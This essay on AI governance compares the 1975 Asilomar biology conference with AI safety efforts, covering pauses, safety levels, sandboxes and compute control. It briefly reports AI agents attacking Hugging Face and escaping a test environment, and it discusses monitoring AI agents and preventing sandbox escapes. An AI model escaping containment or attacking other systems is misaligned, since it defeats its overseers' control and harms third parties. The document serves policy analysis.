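The flu pause held but the 2015 gene-editing statement did not, largely because fewer people could do the flu experiments and a violation would have been easier to notice. The few laboratories able to do them depended on public grants and knew each other. Far more people could edit embryos, and He Jiankui was able to hide his work. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly says that very few people could work with recombinant DNA in 1975, while the tools are now cheap and widespread.

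The condition for ending a pause in research also matters. The 1974 moratorium was to last only until a planned meeting. The flu researchers set an end date for their pause, missed it and eventually decided for themselves that enough countries were ready. The gene-editing summit asked people to wait for a consensus that nobody was responsible for declaring, so He Jiankui could persuade himself that it was time to proceed.

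Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial, because large financial interests make it hard to restrict afterwards. Mirror life is the best case for this view. Nobody has a product to withdraw or a finished experiment to publish, and the scientists who gave up the goal can continue most of their other research. But their restraint is still untested, because Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody could have broken the agreement by now. The test will come if a laboratory gets close, perhaps with private money or in a country whose funders never agreed to refuse to fund such work.

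## How the AI meetings compare with the biologists' meetings

The table compares the 1975 conference with the two AI meetings held at the same site and with "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026.

| | Asilomar 1975 | Asilomar 2009 | Asilomar 2017 | Employee letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new method made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms | Public alarm about superhuman machines, and AI's move into everyday use | Rapid progress in AI, and a search for shared principles | AI was doing more and more of the work of AI development |
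| How specific the feared harm was | Very: for example, cancer genes in gut bacteria | Vague for loss of control, clearer for crime | Broad, from job losses to self-improving systems | One process, but no stated limit |
| Had work stopped? | Yes, on the listed experiments | No | No | Only part of OpenAI's training, after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Who took part | About 150 people, mostly biologists, with reporters present | 25 panel members, nearly all computer scientists | More than 150 researchers, executives and others | 1,324 company employees within a week |
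| What was left out | Weapons and the alteration of human genes | Research limits, in the published findings | Any principle with less than 90% support | An immediate slowdown, and signatures from outside the companies |
| Who could enforce the result | NIH, through its grants | Nobody | Nobody | The US government, if it chose to act |
| What changed within two years | NIH guidelines, and local laws in places such as Cambridge | No project is known to have stopped | No project is known to have stopped | After four months: calls for a slowdown and a voluntary accord, but no law |

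When the biologists met in 1975, work was already on hold. Without an agreement, they would have to extend the halt or restart the experiments without rules, so even people who disliked regulation had a reason to reach one. The AI researchers who met in 2009 and 2017 could return to work whether or not they had agreed on anything.

The biologists were also afraid of what they might do. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as excited by the possible discoveries but terrified of accidentally creating a disease. The 2009 panel was mostly responding to other people's fears. The employees who signed the 2026 letter were more like the biologists, because they were worried about systems they were building.

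### Containment levels for AI

In 1975 a biologist could work out an experiment's class, and the containment it needed, from the source of the DNA and the bacteria that would carry it. The nearest equivalents in AI are the safety levels that companies have written for themselves. Anthropic published a set in 2023, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Its levels require better security for a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for instance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own schemes, with different thresholds.

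AI also has rough counterparts to both kinds of containment. The counterpart to physical containment is running a system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends strict sandboxes for AI agents that do AI research, with no web access and no way for the agents to acquire computing power by themselves. The counterpart to biological containment is weakening the model itself, as the makers of Evo 2 tried to do by leaving data on human viruses out of its training.

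A scale in the style of 1975 for AI systems that help to build their successors might look like this:

- At the lowest level, the system suggests changes to a training program and a person tests them.
- At the next level, agents run experiments on small models, in a sandbox with a fixed amount of computing power.
- At the highest permitted level, agents change the code that trains the company's next major model, and two people have to understand and approve every change.
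- Nobody may yet let agents obtain computing power for themselves or alter the software that monitors them.

Companies would find it hard to agree on where each level of a scale like this begins. Claude already writes most of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, so a rule that two people must understand every change could slow the company down a lot. Each company would probably prefer a boundary just beyond its own current practice. Many of the biologists had a similar bias and thought that only other people's experiments were dangerous.

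Classifying a model is also harder than classifying an experiment. The biologist knew before starting whether the DNA came from a mouse or a frog, but an AI developer finds out much of what a model can do by testing it after training, when the company has spent most of the money. Those tests are becoming less reliable. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models now score so close to the maximum on many tests that the results provide little information, and independent testers do not always confirm what developers report. A single model may also write software, answer questions about viruses and persuade voters, so it could belong to several classes. If the strictest class applied to the whole model, one dangerous ability would restrict every other use.

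Containment is less dependable when the contained system can look for a way out. A weakened bacterium might escape through carelessness or survive unexpectedly, but it could not plan an escape. OpenAI's models found their way out of a test environment in July 2026, so an AI sandbox has to withstand deliberate attempts to escape as well as accidents.

The biggest gap in the comparison is that AI companies want their products to leave the laboratory, and the 1975 conference offers little help with this. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha point out in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the participants did not consider deliberately releasing engineered organisms, because they felt unable to assess or manage the risks reliably. An AI company can't set that question aside, since it makes money by releasing models. The 1975 approach fits best where a company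 uses AI internally to develop more AI, which is also what the employees' letter was about.

### Private money and public money

NIH could impose its 1976 guidelines on most American recombinant DNA researchers because it paid for their work. A similar condition on public research grants today would not cover most notable AI models, since Stanford HAI found that industry produced more than 90% of them in 2025. The most capable models are also the least transparent, because their developers increasingly withhold the training code, dataset size and model size.

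Grace found that in the 1970s companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations did, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. But the guidelines covered how companies worked and set no limit on how fast they brought out products. AI companies might similarly accept rules about sandboxes but resist a compulsory wait between models, because they compete heavily on speed.

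Control over computing power might help enforce rules in AI as NIH's grants did in biology. Tomašev and colleagues call computing power a "natural enforcement point" because autonomous AI research needs a great deal of it, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. The supply is also concentrated, as a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

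Using this power would be a bigger step than the one NIH took. NIH was already paying for the research and only had to add a condition. A government restricting chips or data centres would usually need legal authority, and would be using it against companies spending their own money. It could not easily buy the same influence with grants, since American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025.

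### A large field with a small frontier

According to Grace, the British astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the biologists agreed partly because their field was small, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make agreement harder today. AI research is a much larger field than theirs was.

But only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so a pause in developing them might depend on fewer people than the 1974 moratorium did. The moratorium needed the cooperation of the head of every laboratory able to do the experiments. The size of the field matters more for models that anyone can download and alter.

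The main difficulty at the frontier is that the companies are so closely matched. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in Stanford HAI's comparison. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the gap between American and Chinese systems had earlier shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri argues that countries should therefore not give up safety rules to win a race, because they would gain little from a lead that disappears within months.

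This is a good argument for governments, because the narrow gap makes the race less worth winning for a country. It is less reassuring to a company deciding whether to stop, because a three-month pause could erase the company's whole lead.

Location also made the risk easier to control in 1975. The accident the biologists feared might have spread around the world, but it would have started with a particular culture in a particular room. The head of the laboratory knew which room to close off, and the Cambridge city council had authority over the buildings. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a test at one company became a problem on another company's servers, and no city council could have dealt with that by regulating a building.

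### Grace's six tests

In a 2015 study, Grace examined the 1975 conference to find out whether work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, had named features that made such work look unpromising to him. Grace turned them into six tests and checked whether the conference had the same features. If it had succeeded despite them, they would be a weaker reason for pessimism about AI safety work.

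The first three columns below summarise Grace's tests and findings. The last brings them up to date.

| Feature that makes success less likely | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the problem is unlike earlier ones | Partly; mutants and imported species posed similar problems | More so; people feared government by non-humans or total unemployment | Partly; some incidents resemble ordinary hacking, but loss of control would still be new |
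| Low scientific concern: leading scientists are not worried | No; many of them led the response | Partly; AI researchers rarely led, and expert opinion was mixed | No; leading researchers and company heads have warned the public |
| Complexity: the danger is hard to reason about | Yes | Yes, to a similar degree | Yes |
| Specific solution: the precautions are useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed | Mixed |
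| Little feedback: people can't learn by trial and error | Yes | Yes | Less so for small failures, but still true of the worst ones |
| Early action: work begins at least 15 years before the danger | No | Yes | No, for people who expect the danger soon |

Concern among scientists has changed the most. Three of the five organisers of the 1975 conference won Nobel Prizes, one of them that year. In 2015 AI had no comparable group of leaders calling for action. By 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes the following year, had signed the statement on the risk of extinction. Many researchers still disagree with them, but some famous biologists, including James Watson, also opposed the restrictions on recombinant DNA.

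Grace found that the two fields differed most in how far ahead of the risks they acted. David Baltimore recalled that the participants in 1975 spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because what was already possible kept them busy. In 2015 people working on AI safety were mostly preparing for risks at least 15 years off. By September 2026 Dario Amodei was warning that AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, AI now resembles the biologists' case more closely in this respect, because the time to prepare has nearly run out.

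Feedback has improved less than it might seem. Grace explained feedback using the ocean current that keeps Europe warm, which climate change might stop. Nobody can practise on the current, but if the risk is closely tied to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, people can measure the carbon dioxide to see whether their efforts are working. AI safety needs a similar measure.

Stanford HAI counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But many more people were using AI, so the count could rise even if each system became safer. It also mixes different kinds of harm. A better measure might be how often agents try to escape from a standard sandbox, if all companies ran the same test and published the results. This measure would help only if small escapes in the test were closely related to dangerous ones outside it.

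The result for specific solutions is mixed because AI safety includes such different activities. Software that detects when an agent is about to delete the wrong files is useful to any customer, whether or not AI threatens humanity, but a pause is worthwhile mainly if the danger is real. Even generally useful measures can have drawbacks, since Stanford HAI reports that making a model safer can make it less accurate.

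Overall, the danger from AI now looks more like the biologists' problem than it did in 2015. But the six tests don't cover the people who would have to solve it. Grace separately listed conditions that helped in 1975, including a cooperative funder, a small field and little commercial involvement. AI is further from all three than it was in 2015. Grace later wrote "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI", a post that came before the 2023 pause letter, according to Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*.

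### Can a field pause and start again safely?

People can want AI to follow the biologists' example without believing that recombinant DNA was dangerous. In 1974 the biologists halted a few kinds of experiment, in what the National Library of Medicine calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. They then wrote rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. The halt delayed the experiments by about two years, and the field then flourished. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* credits the biotechnology industry with safely creating products, jobs and wealth, and recommends it as a model for AI.

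In March 1977, amid public protests and threats of legislation, a television interviewer asked Paul Berg about his decision to speak out. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, he replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." On this view, AI companies could pause without first proving that disaster was likely. They would need a short list of what to stop, a date to review the decision and someone to write the rules.

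The biologists' history supports the claim that a field can pause its research and later resume it, but it is much weaker evidence that a field can do so safely when the danger is real. The feared organisms did not exist, so the experiments would have been harmless even if the precautions had been useless.

The biologists also had help from outside. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that their self-policing was a small part of a much larger process. The Cambridge review board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn of 1976, and other places, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, worked out their own rules. Cambridge went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. The city then became a major biotechnology centre, nicknamed "Genetown". The essay concludes that voluntary moratoriums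 have rarely, if ever, been enough.

The essay's history of nuclear research includes a warning that restraint during a race can spur on a rival. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. They refused because they wanted the credit, so he proposed that journals record the date each paper arrived but delay printing it. Some journals did this. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible and pressed their government harder to take them seriously.

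An AI company that suddenly stopped a project could send its rivals the same signal. A public agreement that explained what everyone was stopping, and let outsiders check, would be less likely to send that signal than a quiet one. The biologists made their pause public in 1974 by publishing their list of experiments.

### Berg's doubts about another Asilomar

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg was sceptical that another such meeting could resolve newer controversies in genetics, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. Quartz applied his reasoning to AI in 2023, a few months after Berg died.

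Berg's main point was that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions, so they were free to meet and say what they thought. By 2008 he saw many scientific issues as "beset by economic-self interest". Most AI scientists work for private companies, which have reasons to keep their methods secret. Berg also told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, which is no longer possible in AI.

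The difference in employers affects the risks of a pause and who can order one. A professor who stopped an experiment in 1974 might lose a discovery to a rival but would keep a salary and a laboratory. A company that stops can lose customers, staff and investors within months. The biologists who signed the moratorium mostly ran their own laboratories and could halt the work themselves, but most of the employees who signed the 2026 letter could not, so they appealed to the government. Their employers might have broken antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to stop.

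Events since 2023 mostly support Berg. No leading company carried out the pause requested that year, and Amodei's rivals accepted no specific limit in 2026. Anthropic's short delay before training its next model is the main exception.

But public employment does not guarantee restraint, since He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, was a university scientist. And biotechnology companies obeyed costly rules once NIH had made them standard. Berg's argument therefore explains well why AI companies are unlikely to start a pause by themselves, but it gives less reason to think they would ignore a rule that applied to all of them.

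### Who decides what the problem is

Other critics think the 1975 model was wrong for biology as well as for AI. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its real legacy is an approach to scientific self-regulation rather than the rules it produced. In *CRISPR Democracy*, Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Saha describe how scientists following this approach narrow the question to the risks they understand best. This makes the question technical, so the public has to defer to scientists. Experts treat other concerns as a failure to understand the science, although the people raising them may understand it well and want a different future.

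Green sees the same pattern in technology ethics, where computer scientists and companies turn moral disputes into technical problems, such as how to measure fairness, and so keep authority over those disputes. His clearest example is the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives who wanted a more positive document had them removed. Green compares this to the 1975 organisers' decision to keep weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda.

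The EU's later AI Act strengthens the argument. In it, elected legislators banned some uses of AI, overruling companies that had blocked a committee of experts. The first bans took effect in 2025.

*CRISPR Democracy* cites genetically modified crops as evidence of what happens when experts define a problem too narrowly. The 1975 conference concentrated on keeping organisms inside the laboratory and barely discussed ecology. It did not discuss patents, farmers' livelihoods or food security, which became the main subjects of dispute when companies began selling modified crops. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts and governments restricted imports.

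It is hard to know how much of this a broader conference would have prevented. The disputes came many years later, often in countries with little influence over American research. Medicines made with the same technology met much less resistance, as *CRISPR Democracy* acknowledges, although the same conference had preceded them. People may have been more willing to accept a risk from insulin they needed than from maize that seemed mainly to benefit a company.

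At least one of the AI meetings was broader than the 1975 meeting. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017) that a highlight of Asilomar 2017 was its mixture of computer scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers. They discussed jobs and policy as well as superintelligence. But all of them were invited, so the mixture answers the complaint about missing disciplines better than the complaint about the missing public.

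Experts and the public expect different results from AI, and may want to discuss different things. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. A meeting of experts could easily treat work as a minor issue when most people consider it a serious one.

The critics have a harder time saying who should decide instead. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure among the countries surveyed. A wider range of people attended Asilomar in 2025, but they made many requests and few decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in the 1970s that the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The Cambridge board is a better model, because it made policy in public, a city council could turn its answer into law, and the research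 continued.

### When software does the experiments

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a newer reason to doubt that the biologists' example still applies. They cite the 1975 conference and the bird flu dispute as precedents for researchers restricting dangerous knowledge, but argue that automated research weakens both.

The difficulty of the work long helped protect against misuse. Making a dangerous pathogen took years of training and practical skills that nobody had fully written down. An AI system connected to an automated laboratory might supply those skills to someone who lacked them. It could also produce dangerous findings faster than people could review them, and nobody can reliably withdraw a finding once it has spread.

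Automation also removes some of the informal pressure that worked in the 1970s. Berg began to hold back after a worried colleague telephoned him, and he cared what other scientists thought. Concern for reputation can't restrain software that runs experiments overnight, so its operators have to build the limits in beforehand, and they may not know which experiments it will select.

The evidence for this danger is still incomplete. Tomašev and colleagues write that general-purpose language models add only slightly to the biological risk posed by an internet search, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and provide little evidence about current models. They worry more about specialised tools for biology and chemistry. In one experiment, researchers reversed the goal of a model built to find medicines, and it generated designs for lethal compounds.

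As a remedy, they propose a range of access rules. Trusted institutions could use the most sensitive AI systems through monitored online services that check users' identities and keep records. Other software would screen each synthetic DNA order and predict what the product would do. They admit that attackers might fool this software or use small DNA printers to avoid the laboratories that run it.

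This would be much stricter than a voluntary agreement among scientists, and it would depend on whoever controls the computers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the objection that restricting access concentrates power. Their employer is one of the companies that would gain that power.
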